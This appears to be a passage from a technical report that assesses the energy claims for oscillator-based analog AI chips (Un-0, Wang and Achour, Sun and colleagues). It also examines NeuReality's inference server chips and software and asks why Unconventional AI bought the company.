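Their design has 3,136 oscillators in a 56-by-56 grid. 784 of them represent the pixels of a 28-by-28 grayscale picture, and the rest are hidden oscillators that influence the pixels. The final phases of the pixel oscillators are the picture, so there is no decoder. Each oscillator is coupled to 24 others, most of them nearby, and each coupling has 4-bit precision.

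To estimate the power, Wang and Achour started from a real chip. Graber and Hofmann had built a network of 1,440 oscillators for solving optimization problems, using a 28-nanometer manufacturing process. It drew 460.3 milliwatts. The published breakdown gave 113.3 microwatts (μW) for each oscillator and about 23 μW for each coupling. Wang and Achour added 10 percent to the couplings for the wiring and scaled the result up:

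113.3 + 24 × 23 × 1.1 ≈ 721 μW per oscillator

3,136 × 721 μW ≈ 2.3 W for the grid

They assume that a picture takes 1,000 cycles at 100 million cycles per second, or 10 microseconds. At 2.3 W, that comes to 23 μJ per picture. For digital image generators they cite 7 to 79 mJ per picture, from a 2025 paper on optical image generators by Chen and colleagues. On these figures the oscillators would use between 300 and 3,400 times less energy, a range that includes the company's 1,000-fold goal. Their abstract gives a smaller improvement of two orders of magnitude.

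About 84 percent of the estimated power goes into the couplings, so the result depends heavily on their number and the precision they need. In this type of circuit, each coupling is a programmable group of switches, and every extra bit of precision doubles the size of the group. Going from 4 bits to 8 therefore multiplies the energy by 16. Connecting every oscillator to all 3,135 others multiplies it by about 110.

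| Design with 3,136 oscillators | Energy per picture | Saving against 7–79 mJ |
|---|---|---|
| 24 couplings each, 4-bit | 23 μJ | 300 to 3,400 times |
| 24 couplings each, 8-bit | 0.36 mJ | 19 to 220 times |
| All-to-all couplings, 4-bit | 2.5 mJ | 3 to 32 times |
| All-to-all couplings, 8-bit | 40 mJ | at best 2 times |

The first three energy figures are Wang and Achour's, and the last comes from putting both changes into their formula. The all-to-all version with 4-bit couplings would draw about 250 W while running, as much as many GPUs. The formula slightly overstates the power needed for higher precision, because it multiplies the oscillators' own power by 16 as well as the couplings'. Scaling only the couplings' power gives 0.31 mJ for the 8-bit design, which barely affects the comparison.

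The 23 μJ figure has weaknesses, most of which suggest the true number is higher. Wang and Achour did not lay out the chip, and they warn that the wiring's area could raise the power. Their best pictures needed couplings that change three times during each run. A designer could do this by reading out the phases and reprogramming the chip, by building four copies of the grid and passing the phases along, or by putting a small memory and timing circuit at every coupling. All three take energy that the power formula leaves out.

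The task is also very easy. The pictures come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from a similar set of small clothing pictures. Wang and Achour compared their design's picture quality with that of two other models intended for unusual hardware, but not with that of the digital generators behind the 7 to 79 mJ range. If the design's pictures are worse than those generators' pictures, a large energy saving would be worth less than the ratio suggests.

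Their results also suggest that a company could not simply delete most of Un-0's couplings to match the sparse grid's energy use and expect similar pictures. With the plain Kuramoto equation, their design scored an FID of 289 on the digits, which is very poor. It reached 27.6 only after they added terms that lock each oscillator to a reference signal. Un-0 does use the plain equation, but with the help of all-to-all couplings and a trained decoder.

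### Precision and noise

The 16-fold penalty for 8-bit couplings matters only if a model needs them, which so far looks unlikely. After retraining with 4-bit couplings, Wang and Achour's model scored 27.2 on the digits, about the same as its 27.6 at full precision. Quality fell at lower precision, as the score rose to 32.9 at 3 bits and 53.9 at 2 bits. Sun and colleagues' oscillators also did as well at 4 bits as at full precision, and their Ising version's score never worsened by as much as half a point.

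Those tests used errors in the stored values, which stay fixed while the circuit runs. Noise disturbs the phases during the run. It also limits how much energy a designer can save, because smaller currents use less power but make the random fluctuations larger relative to the signal. Wang and Achour added random disturbances to their 4-bit model and trained it to tolerate them. At the lowest noise level, the score on the digits worsened slightly, to 29.1. With twice as much noise it was 36.7, and with four times as much it was 54.5, as bad as cutting the couplings to 2 bits.

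The clothing pictures were less sensitive to noise, and their score even improved at the lowest noise level. A moderately noisy circuit could therefore work. It would take measurements to find out how noisy an oscillator chip with thousands of elements would be, and whether larger and more detailed pictures would tolerate as much noise.

### The wiring limit

Wiring is the harder problem. Connecting every pair in a network of N oscillators takes N(N − 1)/2 connections, so doubling the number of oscillators roughly quadruples the number of connections. Wang and Achour compare two fabricated chips, both made in a 65-nanometer process and 1.44 square millimeters in area. The chip that connects each oscillator only to its neighbors has room for 560 oscillators, while the one that connects every oscillator to every other has room for 30.

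The 30 oscillators form 435 pairs. Connecting all 560 oscillators in the same way would take 156,520 connections. Connections take up most of the area even in sparse designs. In another chip that Wang and Achour cite, each oscillator connects only to the eight around it, and the oscillators occupy less than 5 percent of the area.

The small version of Un-0 has 4,096 oscillators, which form about 8.4 million pairs. If each pair took up as much area as on the 30-oscillator chip, the model would need roughly 28,000 square millimeters of silicon, more than 30 times the area of the largest chip that standard equipment can print in one piece. Newer processes and simpler couplings would greatly reduce that area, so such a chip may still be possible. But the fabricated all-to-all chip that Sun and colleagues cite has only 48 ring oscillators, while the largest Un-0 has 16,384.

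Besides taking up space, long wires need more energy to drive, because they hold more charge, and they delay signals. At 100 million cycles per second, one cycle lasts 10 nanoseconds, so a delay of one nanosecond shifts a phase by 36°. The receiving oscillator would then respond to an out-of-date phase from the other oscillator. Training could allow for known, steady delays, but they would differ slightly from chip to chip.

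The obvious remedy is to connect each oscillator to only a few others, as Wang and Achour did. Information can still cross the grid by passing from neighbor to neighbor, and their hidden oscillators help make up for the missing links. Without the hidden oscillators, the score on the digits worsened from 27.6 to 43.0. Sun and colleagues say they have not yet explored sparse connections in their own models. The oscillator design that uses the least energy is therefore not the one that makes the most convincing pictures, and nobody has yet shown that a sparse network can make pictures as good as Un-0's.

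### When the decoder uses most of the energy

Sun and colleagues are far more optimistic about all-to-all connections. They designed a circuit for the Ising version of their model, with resistors as the couplings, and simulated it transistor by transistor, including the electrical effects of the wires in the layout. The simulated circuit had 64 elements and produced MNIST digits. It took 10.1 nanoseconds and used 0.216 nJ per picture.

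The figure they emphasize, 110.6 nJ, is a projection from the small circuit to one with 4,096 elements. If the density of connections stays the same, the power of the couplings grows with the square of the number of elements, and the core draws 8.05 W for 10.1 nanoseconds, using 81 nJ. If each element instead keeps roughly the same number of connections, the core draws only 1.37 W but takes 80.8 nanoseconds, using 110.6 nJ. They chose the higher result, but neither is based on a layout of the full-size circuit. Going from 64 elements to 4,096 multiplies the possible pairs by about 4,000, and wiring problems that are barely noticeable in the small circuit could dominate in the large one.

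Their projection for oscillators is similar, at 84 nJ for 4,096. It starts from simulated circuits with 64 and 128 oscillators.

These figures leave out the decoder, which performs about 86 million multiplications per picture in the 4,096-element model. Sun and colleagues assumed it would run on compute-in-memory hardware, which does its arithmetic inside the memory array that stores the weights. They multiplied the number of operations by the energy per operation measured on fabricated compute-in-memory chips, which gave 4.6 to 5.7 μJ per picture. Together, the core and the decoder would use about 5.9 μJ.

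The core thus accounts for about 2 percent of the energy. If it used none, the total would fall only from 5.85 to 5.74 μJ, while halving the decoder's energy would cut the total by nearly half. The difference in time is even larger, with the decoder taking about 57 microseconds and the core less than 0.1. When the dynamics use this little energy, the way to save more is to shrink the decoder, which means having the analog core do more of the computation.

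The decoder's hardware matters just as much. Sun and colleagues estimate that the same core with its decoder on a GPU would use millijoules in total. The drop from there to 5.9 μJ comes entirely from moving the decoder, a conventional neural network, to more efficient hardware. A conventional image generator could also run on compute-in-memory chips, which would remove part of the advantage over GPUs.

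The complete system would still beat the 1,000-fold goal on this task, on paper. Sun and colleagues measured a dozen or so conventional generators on an Nvidia L40S, a data-center GPU. Most used orders of magnitude more energy than the version with the GPU decoder, which uses far more than 5.9 μJ. The comparison is between measurements of real hardware and projections for hardware that does not exist, and it concerns images of 32 by 32 pixels.

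### Two estimates that disagree

The two papers' energy estimates for the same kind of machine differ by a factor of about 50,000. Wang and Achour's formula, applied to 4,096 oscillators with all-to-all couplings, gives a power of about 425 W and an energy of 4.2 mJ per picture. Sun and colleagues project 84 nJ per picture.

Part of the gap arises because Wang and Achour allow 10 microseconds per picture, while the simulated circuit with 128 oscillators finished in 0.18. The rest comes mostly from the couplings. Each one drew about 23 μW on the chip that Graber and Hofmann built. Sun and colleagues' simulated circuit with 64 oscillators drew around 2.3 mW in total, or just over 1 μW for each of its 2,016 possible pairs of oscillators, including the power the oscillators themselves used. Different kinds of coupling circuit could explain some of this difference, and Graber and Hofmann were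 not designing for the lowest possible power, but only their figure comes from a physical chip.

If Sun and colleagues are right, the oscillators could use ten times as much energy as projected and the total would rise by only about 1 μJ. If the couplings of a full-size chip behaved like Graber and Hofmann's, the oscillators would use more than 99 percent of the energy and most of the saving would be lost. Measurements from a fabricated chip with even a few hundred fully connected oscillators would narrow the range of estimates considerably. Unconventional AI's test chips could provide these measurements if they contain such a network and the company publishes the results.

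### Language models

Un-0 and both energy estimates concern image generation. Generating small images with less energy would do little to cut the energy use of a data center that mostly serves chatbots. The company's page for Un-0 offers only image generators, and Unconventional AI does not appear to have published a language-model result in 2026.

Elsewhere, Swartz's *KOLM-Hybrid-1* describes a language model that keeps one of the two main parts of the standard design and replaces the other with Kuramoto oscillators. Its successor, *KOLM-Alpha*, uses oscillators for both. These are one developer's software models, so they are weak evidence about what a chip could do, but they suggest that such models can at least be trained.

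The October 2026 survey by Allibhoy and Pasqualetti sets out a theoretical route. Large language models use a design called the transformer. Its central operation, attention, determines how much each token (a word or piece of a word) should influence the model's treatment of every other token. The model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It scores one token's query against every token's key by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for that token is the weighted average of all the values.

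In the oscillator version, every word has one free oscillator and one anchor, an oscillator whose phase stays fixed at a value learned in training. The strength of the coupling Wᵢⱼ between free oscillator i and anchor j depends on how well query i matches key j. In the simplest case, where each state is an angle, the free oscillator follows

dφᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ sin(αⱼ − φᵢ)

where φᵢ is its phase and αⱼ is the phase of anchor j. This is the Kuramoto equation with the partners held still. The free oscillators do not influence one another, and each settles at a compromise between the anchors that pull on it.

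In a three-word text, the anchors could be at 0°, 120° and 240°. If a word's query matches the first key well and the others badly, its couplings might be 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The two weak pulls balance, so the oscillator settles at the first anchor, 0°. The hardware then scores its closeness to each anchor as 1 plus the cosine of the angle between them. The scores are 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which are scaled to add up to 1, so the first word receives two-thirds of the attention and the others a sixth each. If the couplings are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the oscillator settles at 60°, halfway between the first two anchors. Those two words then receive half the attention each, and the third receives none.

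Synchronization has thus replaced softmax in this example, but it focuses attention less sharply. No word here can receive more than two-thirds of the attention, whereas softmax can give nearly all of it to a single word. The survey reports that attention using 32-dimensional oscillators did slightly worse than softmax on two small tasks, recognizing spoken keywords and making verbs agree with their subjects. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti also suggest letting the free oscillators influence one another, because a related model with interacting units did better than softmax.

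The difficulty is that much of the work stays digital. In the design that the survey describes, a digital front end compares every query with every key to supply the couplings, and a digital back end uses the resulting weights to average the values. Those two steps contain most of the multiplications in attention, and the oscillators replace only the operation between them. By the formula for partial savings, replacing that operation alone cannot save anywhere near a factor of 1,000. The scheme also doesn't change a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each word separately and usually hold most of the model's parameters.

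The couplings also depend on the text. An image generator can keep nearly all of its couplings fixed from one picture to the next, but here each new text needs new couplings in every attention layer. A 1,000-word text needs up to a million couplings per set, and transformers usually compute many sets in each layer. Sun and colleagues designed their image model to avoid this kind of reprogramming, which text requires on a much larger scale.

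A language model built entirely from oscillators, with fixed couplings in place of today's weights, would avoid that problem but would need far more oscillators than the 48 on the fabricated chip. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti note that the largest AI models have hundreds of billions of parameters. Holding 100 billion couplings in a single all-to-all network would take about 316,000 oscillators. A smaller chip would have to load the model in portions from memory, possibly for every word it produced, and would again use energy to move the data.

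## What NeuReality built: the system around the accelerator

NeuReality makes the parts of a server that do work an accelerator cannot, such as receiving requests from the network, decompressing photographs and scheduling customers' requests. If those parts are slow, the accelerator sits idle, however efficient it is.

### One request through an ordinary server

Suppose a user sends a photograph to a service that identifies what is in it. The server's network interface card, or NIC, receives the file in small packets and copies them into main memory.

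The host processor does nearly everything else until the model runs. Its operating system puts the packets back in order and passes the file to the serving program. The program decodes the JPEG into pixels, resizes and crops the picture to the model's input size, and rescales the color values to the range used in training. It then queues the request and groups it with others into a batch, because accelerators work most efficiently on many inputs at once. The host then copies the batch into the accelerator's memory and starts the model.

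The accelerator returns a list of scores. The host turns the highest score into a label, such as "dog", and the network card sends it to the user.

The accelerator waits whenever it finishes a batch before the host has prepared another. Say the host needs 10 milliseconds to prepare a batch and the accelerator needs 4 to process it. Even if the host prepares one batch while the accelerator works on another, a new batch arrives only every 10 milliseconds, so the accelerator is busy 40 percent of the time. Doubling the accelerator's speed would lower that to 20 percent without increasing output, while doubling the host's speed would raise it to 80 percent and double the output.

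A text prompt is far smaller than a photograph and easy to split into tokens. But a large language model often runs on several accelerators that exchange partial results for every token, so they also wait for one another and for the network between them.

### What idle time costs

The owner of an accelerator pays for it by the hour, through rent or depreciation, whether or not it is working. The cost of each result is therefore

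cost per output = hourly cost / (maximum outputs per hour × utilization)

Suppose a server costs $10 an hour and can classify at most 1 million pictures in that time. At 40 percent utilization, it classifies 400,000, at a cost of $25 per million. At 80 percent, the cost is $12.50 per million. The dollar amounts are invented, but with a fixed hourly cost, doubling utilization always halves the cost per output.

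Electricity use falls by less, because an idle accelerator draws less power than a busy one. If it drew 20 percent of full power while idle, going from 40 to 80 percent utilization would cut its energy per picture by only about 19 percent. A server at 40 percent utilization can produce at most 2.5 times as much from the same accelerators, so better hosting alone could not come near Unconventional AI's 1,000-fold goal.

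How much time accelerators spend idle is uncertain. AIwire's *NeuReality Launches Accelerator-Agnostic NR1 Chip for AI Inference at Scale* (2025), a reprinted company announcement, puts average utilization in conventional inference servers at 30 to 50 percent, but NeuReality has an interest in a low figure. Some idle time also has nothing to do with the host. If few people use a service at night, for example, a faster host won't reduce the time its accelerators sit idle.

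Utilization also doesn't measure how well an accelerator uses its busy time. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described one configuration in which raising the speed of each user's replies from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Smaller batches give each user a faster reply but spread the GPU's cost over fewer people, so an operator could have very busy GPUs and still pay a lot for each token.

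### The NR1 chip

The NR1 combines the work of the host processor and the network card on one chip. According to The Next Platform's *NeuReality Wants Its NR2 To Be Your Arm CPU For AI*, it has eight general-purpose Arm-designed cores, 32 signal processors and four video engines. Half of the signal processors are designed for audio. The chip also has two 100-gigabit-per-second network ports.

In a server with an NR1, the photograph arrives at one of these ports. A decoder circuit turns the JPEG into pixels, and the signal processors resize, crop and rescale the picture. The chip then passes it to the accelerator over PCIe, the standard connection between components in a server, and sends the accelerator's answer back to the user through the network port.

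NeuReality calls the circuit that coordinates all this the AI-Hypervisor, and describes it as a hardware sequencer that controls the chip's processing units and moves data between them. In an ordinary server, software on the host manages each handover, often by copying data from one area of memory to another. The NR1 still has a CPU, whose Arm cores run the operating system and management software, but the CPU no longer handles most of the data.

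In *Neureality Builds DPU for AI*, the independent analyst Joshi compares the NR1 to a data processing unit, a chip that takes networking work off the CPU, and notes that NeuReality extended the idea to preparing AI data. The NR1-M is a plug-in card with one NR1, and the NR1-S is a server that pairs several of these cards with another company's accelerators. NeuReality used Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 Ultra accelerators in its first such server, and by May 2025 it was supplying the server with language models already installed.

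The NR1 came out in stages. On 13 September 2023, NeuReality (2023) announced that it had sent the finished design to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, a step known as tape-out, for production in a 7-nanometer process. Techtime's *NeuReality Launches NR1 AI Inference Solution in Time to Unleash Generative AI* (2023) carried the launch announcement two months later, with NeuReality promising to ship by the end of the year. NeuReality later said the chip arrived and was activated in the first quarter of 2024, and in June 2024 it described the server as commercially available.

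CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers an EU-funded project from July 2024 to June 2025, describes the chip's progress in more detail. Companies normally write the text of these reports themselves. According to this one, NeuReality spent the year moving from early checks of the manufactured chip to a fully functional server that customers could try. The NR1 is therefore a working product, but NeuReality was still validating it well after advertising it for sale.

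### What the performance tests measured

NeuReality began making performance claims before it had a finished chip. In its September 2023 tape-out announcement, the company said that the NR1 had delivered ten times the performance of conventional systems at the same cost "in trials". TSMC had not yet made the chip, so the trials must have used a prototype or a simulation. They most likely used FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, because NeuReality had built its earlier systems from them.

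NeuReality ran the first tests on manufactured chips in May 2024. Two of its executives, Khermosh and Avital (2024), published the results in *Knocking Down AI Inference Cost and Energy Barriers*, which compares NR1-S servers containing Qualcomm accelerators with conventional servers containing Nvidia GPUs. The table shows their main results, along with a language-model test from the EU project.

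| Task and model | Hardware with NR1 | Baseline | Reported advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, ResNet-50 | Qualcomm AI 100 Ultra | Conventional server with Nvidia GPUs | 13 to 15 times better cost and energy efficiency |
| Speech recognition, Wav2Vec2 | 10 NR1-M cards and 10 AI 100 Ultra | Conventional server with Nvidia L40S GPUs | 8 to 10 times better cost and energy efficiency |
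| Detecting a chatbot user's intent, RoBERTa | 16 AI 100 Ultra | Conventional server with Nvidia L40S GPUs | 5 to 6 times better cost and energy efficiency |
| Language model, Llama 3.1 70B | NR1 system at Cirrascale | Conventional CPU-based configuration | More than 60 percent higher performance |

The systems compared in 2024 differed in their accelerators as well as their hosts. Qualcomm designed its chips for inference, while Nvidia's H100 and L40S also handle training, and a buyer pays for that flexibility. Some of the advantage would presumably have remained if the Qualcomm chips had been in an ordinary server. The results show that a complete NeuReality and Qualcomm system can be cheaper to run, but not how much of the saving came from the NR1.

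NeuReality reported that the cost of processing 1 million seconds of speech fell from 43 cents to 5 cents, a factor of 8.6. For the same kind of test, Khermosh and Avital report 3.2 times the performance per dollar of the L40S server. The two figures probably differ because they cover different costs or use different baselines.

A test of Nvidia's GPUs alone gives better evidence for a host bottleneck. A single L40S classified 40,000 pictures per second, so eight should have classified 320,000. Together they classified 190,000, or 59 percent of that. By the utilization formula, each picture took about 1.7 times as much GPU time as it should have.

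The network may explain part of this shortfall. ResNet-50 normally takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150 kilobytes each uncompressed. The clients in this test sent pictures already prepared for the model, so 320,000 a second would have required about 385 gigabits per second. The test server that Khermosh and Avital describe had four 100-gigabit ports. If the L40S server had the same ports, its GPUs could hardly have reached full speed with any host processor. But real users mostly send compressed files, and the server's performance fell further when it also had to decode JPEGs, which suggests that the host caused that part of the problem.

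The NR1 scaled much more smoothly. According to CORDIS, one NR1-M card handled 22,000 pictures per second and ten handled 220,000. This is partly to be expected, because each accelerator had its own NR1, whereas the eight L40S GPUs shared a host. Ten conventional servers with one accelerator each might also scale perfectly, but they would cost far more. Ten NR1 cards with their accelerators handled only 16 percent more pictures per second than the eight L40S GPUs, so NeuReality's case depends on price and power use.

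### The smaller gain for language models

The Llama test is more relevant to current data centers, and its gain was much smaller. Cirrascale, a cloud company that rents out AI hardware, hosted the test, and according to CORDIS, joint work with Cirrascale and Qualcomm confirmed the gain. A 60 percent improvement is useful, but it doesn't fit well with NeuReality's claim that the NR1 raises utilization from about 30 percent to 100. If the NR1 kept the accelerators fully busy, the conventional configuration must already have kept them busy about 62 percent of the time. If the conventional configuration managed only 30 percent, the NR1 reached about 48 percent.

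NeuReality has also claimed up to 6.5 times as many tokens for the same cost and power, with the same model and accelerator. Better utilization can't account for all of that, since going from 30 percent to 100 percent gives a factor of 3.3, and starting from 40 percent gives 2.5. The rest would have to come from hosting that costs less and uses less power, which would let a buyer fit more accelerators into the same budget.

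NeuReality estimates on its partners page that every dollar spent on accelerators requires another $3 for the components around them. If utilization starts at 40 percent, the NR1 would have to cut that $3 to about 54 cents to reach the 6.5-fold gain. The estimate is hard to believe for servers full of GPUs that cost $40,000 to $50,000 each, according to The Next Platform, but it may be more accurate for cheap accelerators.

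Tanach, NeuReality's chief executive, gave The Next Platform a more modest range in August 2025, claiming a two- to threefold improvement in cost for language models and as much as tenfold for preparing images and other media. The difference is plausible because a photograph or recording needs much more preparation than a prompt. AMD has claimed that using its best host processor instead of Intel's improves inference performance by just under 10 percent. AMD compared two strong conventional chips, so its figure doesn't limit what a specialized design could achieve, but it does suggest that many operators have little to gain from changing hosts.

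### Customers and independent tests

The EU project account names three organizations that began pilots of the NR1: Cirrascale, the financial company Fidelity, and Rebellions, a South Korean maker of AI accelerators. In May 2025 NeuReality said it had already deployed its server with unnamed cloud and financial services customers, a description that fits Cirrascale and Fidelity. Customers often run pilots before paying much for a product, and neither NeuReality nor the three organizations appear to have announced a large order.

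The company's longer list of partners includes AMD, IBM, Lenovo and Qualcomm. Some of these companies supply components or might resell the server, so the list is not evidence of sales. Cirrascale also endorsed the NR1 at its launch in 2023, before the chip had come back from the factory.

No independent laboratory appears to have published measurements of the NR1. The Cirrascale test, run outside NeuReality, comes closest, but Cirrascale was a business partner and Qualcomm sells the accelerators. A convincing test would run a current language model on identical accelerators, once with an NR1 and once with a good conventional host, and report the price and power draw of both systems.

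### The NR2 AI-SuperNIC

In September 2025, NeuReality announced the first chip of its second generation, the NR2 AI-SuperNIC, a network chip for large groups of accelerators. Its planned speed is 1.6 terabits per second, eight times the combined speed of the NR1's two ports. The chip sends data from one accelerator to accelerators in other servers without routing it through the host processor.

NeuReality also plans to have the network chip add up results as data passes through it. When four accelerators share a calculation, each may end up with a partial result, and all four may need the total. Normally they exchange the partial results and spend time adding them up. With the network chip doing the addition, each accelerator would receive the total and could continue with the model.

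For small messages, delay matters more than bandwidth. At 1.6 terabits per second, a 10-kilobyte message takes 50 nanoseconds to transmit, so a 1-microsecond delay in the network chip would make up 95 percent of the total time. In *CEO Interview with Moshe Tanach of NeuReality* (Nenni, 2026), Tanach said the NR2 would have a delay below 500 nanoseconds, compared with more than a microsecond for the leading products from Nvidia and Broadcom. He also gave a power draw of 2.5 watts per 100 gigabits per second, which comes to 40 watts at full speed.

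These figures are for a chip that was still in development at the time of the January 2026 interview. NeuReality had planned to supply selected customers in the second half of 2026 and begin mass production in 2027. No customer appears to have reported receiving the chip by early December 2026, so the AI-SuperNIC should count as announced but not shipped.

### The AI-CPU

NeuReality has used the name "AI-CPU" for two chips. Its announcements from 2025 onward often call the NR1 the "NR1 AI-CPU", while the NR2 AI-CPU is a much larger host processor with up to 128 cores. NeuReality's own product list in March 2026 included the NR1 AI-CPU but not the NR2, though a reader of the product list in EconoTimes could easily assume that the NR2 was on sale.

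The NR2 AI-CPU would receive requests, coordinate the accelerators and send out tokens as the model produced them. It would also manage the KV cache, which stores the keys and values for text a language model has already processed so that the model does not have to recalculate them for every new token.

AIwire's *NeuReality Advances AI Head Node Architecture with Next-Gen NR2 Chip* (2025) reported that NeuReality justified the design by arguing that faster GPUs lose much of their value if the host can't keep up. The company chose to base the processor on a ready-made set of Arm designs, which would save it from developing the cores itself. In August 2025 The Next Platform expected the processor to launch in 2026 and ship in volume in 2027. A month later NeuReality said it would produce the networking part first and package the processor with it afterwards. The company does not appear to have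 shipped or sampled the NR2 AI-CPU, which makes the processor the least far along of the four products.

### NEXUS

The newest product, NR-NEXUS, is software that NeuReality calls an inference operating system. Knowles (2026), in *NeuReality launches NR-NEXUS for AI inference scale*, describes it as a layer that manages the programs and machines involved in inference. It assigns incoming requests to machines, and users get back text or other outputs. It doesn't replace Linux on each machine.

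One of NEXUS's main techniques is to handle the two phases of running a language model separately. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, and its speed is limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. During decode, it generates one token at a time, and as Nvidia explains, its speed is limited by how fast the chip can read from memory. According to The Next Web's *NeuReality taps former Google AI director to steer its inference operating system*, NEXUS assigns the phases to different hardware, so an operator can use a suitable chip for each.

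Splitting the phases requires moving the KV cache from the prefill machine to the decode machine. For Llama 3.1 70B at 16-bit precision, the cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 3.3 gigabytes for a prompt of 10,000 tokens. Sending that over one of the NR1's 100-gigabit ports would take about a quarter of a second. At the NR2's planned 1.6 terabits per second, it would take 16 milliseconds. NEXUS and the AI-SuperNIC would therefore complement each other, although NEXUS can run on other companies' hardware.

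NeuReality says NEXUS works with any CPU, GPU or network card, so a customer can buy it without buying an NR1. The Next Web says the company has moved from custom chips toward software, which suggests that the NR1 was hard to sell, though NeuReality has not said so. NeuReality launched a trial version of NEXUS with unnamed test customers on 12 March 2026. It planned a full commercial release later that year but does not appear to have announced one by early December.

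### Competition from Nvidia and other chipmakers

NeuReality correctly saw that a weak host wastes expensive accelerators, but larger companies saw it too. Nvidia designed its Grace processor to work with its own GPUs and followed it with Vera. Nvidia lists Vera with 88 cores and a memory bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second, nearly five times that of the NR1. It also cites favorable results from Phoronix, a hardware-testing site, while the NR1 lacks such outside measurements. Mujtaba (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's Next-Gen Rosa CPU To Feature Rigel "Arm v9.2" Cores* that Nvidia is already preparing a successor called Rosa.

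Nvidia also competes with the other two NeuReality products. Nvidia's *Accelerated Computing, Networking Drive Supercomputing in Age of AI* presents its BlueField-4 data processing unit and ConnectX-9 network card. Nvidia's Dynamo software coordinates prefill and decode across machines, much as NEXUS does. A customer who buys the GPUs, host processors, network and software from Nvidia gets components designed and tested together. NeuReality would have to offer that customer enough of an improvement to justify the extra work of combining products from different suppliers.

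The largest cloud companies are also hard to win as customers because they design their own host processors. Amazon has Graviton and Microsoft has Cobalt, both based on Arm designs, as is the NR1. In software, The Next Web names three better-funded competitors: Baseten, Fireworks AI and Modal Labs. Baseten announced a $300 million funding round at a $5 billion valuation.

The Next Platform still saw room for an independent supplier. Nvidia sells Grace and Vera as part of a complete system, which leaves other server makers little to add. Neither chip has as many cores as the largest planned NR2. Tanach estimated that Intel and AMD earned $32 billion a year from data-center CPUs, with 20 percent of that, or $6.4 billion, coming from AI systems. Even a small share of the $6.4 billion would have been a good business for a company of 80 people.

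Companies that make accelerators but no host processor may need such a supplier most. They can't offer customers a complete system like Nvidia's, and developing a host chip, a network chip and the software would take them years. NeuReality included semiconductor companies among the intended buyers of NEXUS, and one of its three named pilot customers for the NR1, Rebellions, makes accelerators.

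## Why a research company bought a product team

NeuReality's engineers have designed digital chips, while Unconventional AI wants to build a largely analog one. Rao told Reuters the purchase was a matter of timing. Nellis reports that when Unconventional AI raised its $475 million in December 2025, it expected to spend three years on research and development and to take five years to develop a product. By October 2026 it had already developed one test chip and nearly finished a second, and Rao credited AI tools with the speed. He said the company had its research side in place and "now we've got to build up the production bones".

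The five years probably include the three years of research, because Krishnamoorthy's slides also allow five years for the efficiency goal. On that schedule, the first product would have been ready at about the end of 2030. Rao evidently expects to have it sooner, but Nellis does not give a new date.

### What is public about the test chips

Nellis's article appears to be the only public source on the two chips. It doesn't give their size, their manufacturer or any test results. "Developed" could mean that engineers had finished the first design or had working silicon in the laboratory, which can be months apart. NeuReality waited roughly four to six months between sending the NR1 to TSMC and getting it back. Rao's interview came only four months after the release of Un-0, when The Next Web described the hardware as not yet existing. But a small chip made in an older process can come back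 faster than the NR1 did, so either meaning is possible.

The chips may not both contain oscillators. According to a16z's jobs page, Unconventional AI also planned to pursue other approaches in parallel, including resistive computing, which does arithmetic with adjustable resistors, and neuromorphic computing, which imitates nerve cells.

Job postings give some idea of what the company was building. In February, Unconventional AI's *AI Silicon, Analog Design* (2026) advertised for an engineer to take analog circuits from specification to the layout file that goes to the factory, preferably with experience of 22-nanometer, 12-nanometer or newer processes. The company advertised for verification engineers in April. By June, Unconventional AI's *AI Silicon, Digital Design Engineer* (2026) was advertising for someone to lead the design of the CPU, memory and interfaces around the analog circuits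 and to improve the tools for "rapid tapeout". The company was therefore already looking for digital chip designers four months before it announced that it was buying NeuReality, which had a team of them.

### AI tools in chip design

Rao did not tell Reuters which AI tools the company used or what it used them for. The June posting lists experience with generative AI coding tools as useful but not required. In July the company advertised for an engineer to build systems that let coding agents keep and share what they learn about a developer's work, according to Unconventional AI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026). The engineer would support simulation, model training and hardware verification, which suggests the company was using AI throughout its research.

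Work elsewhere makes Rao's explanation believable. Designers describe digital circuits in code, and language models write code well. Peddie (2026) reports in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* that a system from the startup Architect Labs produced an AI accelerator's circuit code, tests, firmware and drivers in under two weeks. The design runs on an FPGA. In *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, Downing (2026) describes Frostbite, a processor with a new architecture designed by AI agents. In tests before manufacture, it had 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core, or 3.83 times on the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned.

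Analog circuit design is harder to automate than digital design because an analog circuit's behavior depends on the size and position of individual transistors, which the code for a digital circuit leaves out, but design software is starting to cover it too. Siemens (2026) includes analog design among the jobs that its Fuse agent, launched in March, can coordinate. The closest precedent for Unconventional AI is Normal Computing, a startup founded in 2022 that uses the random behavior of physical circuits to compute. Fortune (2026) reports that Normal uses its own AI design software and has taped out a prototype chip.

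AI can shorten design much more than manufacturing. Suppose a test chip needs 12 months of design and 6 months of fabrication and testing. Tools that made design ten times faster would cut the total from 18 months to just over 7, most of it fabrication and testing. An experienced team can help by finding mistakes before the design goes to the factory, since each one found afterward can require another round of manufacturing.

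### From architecture to tape-out

Oscillator chips already exist in laboratories. *Computing with oscillators from theoretical underpinnings to applications and demonstrators* (Todri-Sanial, Delacour and colleagues, 2024) reviews many circuit designs, and Wang and Achour cite a 1,968-node ring-oscillator chip that other researchers built for optimization problems. A laboratory chip can succeed if a few copies work under their designers' supervision, but turning it into a product requires thousands of copies that work in other people's data centers.

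The architecture specifies the chip's parts and how they connect. NeuReality's engineers have done this for the NR1, and the CPU, memory and interfaces in Unconventional AI's job postings would be familiar to them. The new decisions are how many oscillators to include and which to connect. The wiring limits make these the hardest choices in the design, and NeuReality's work on the NR1 offers little guidance on them.

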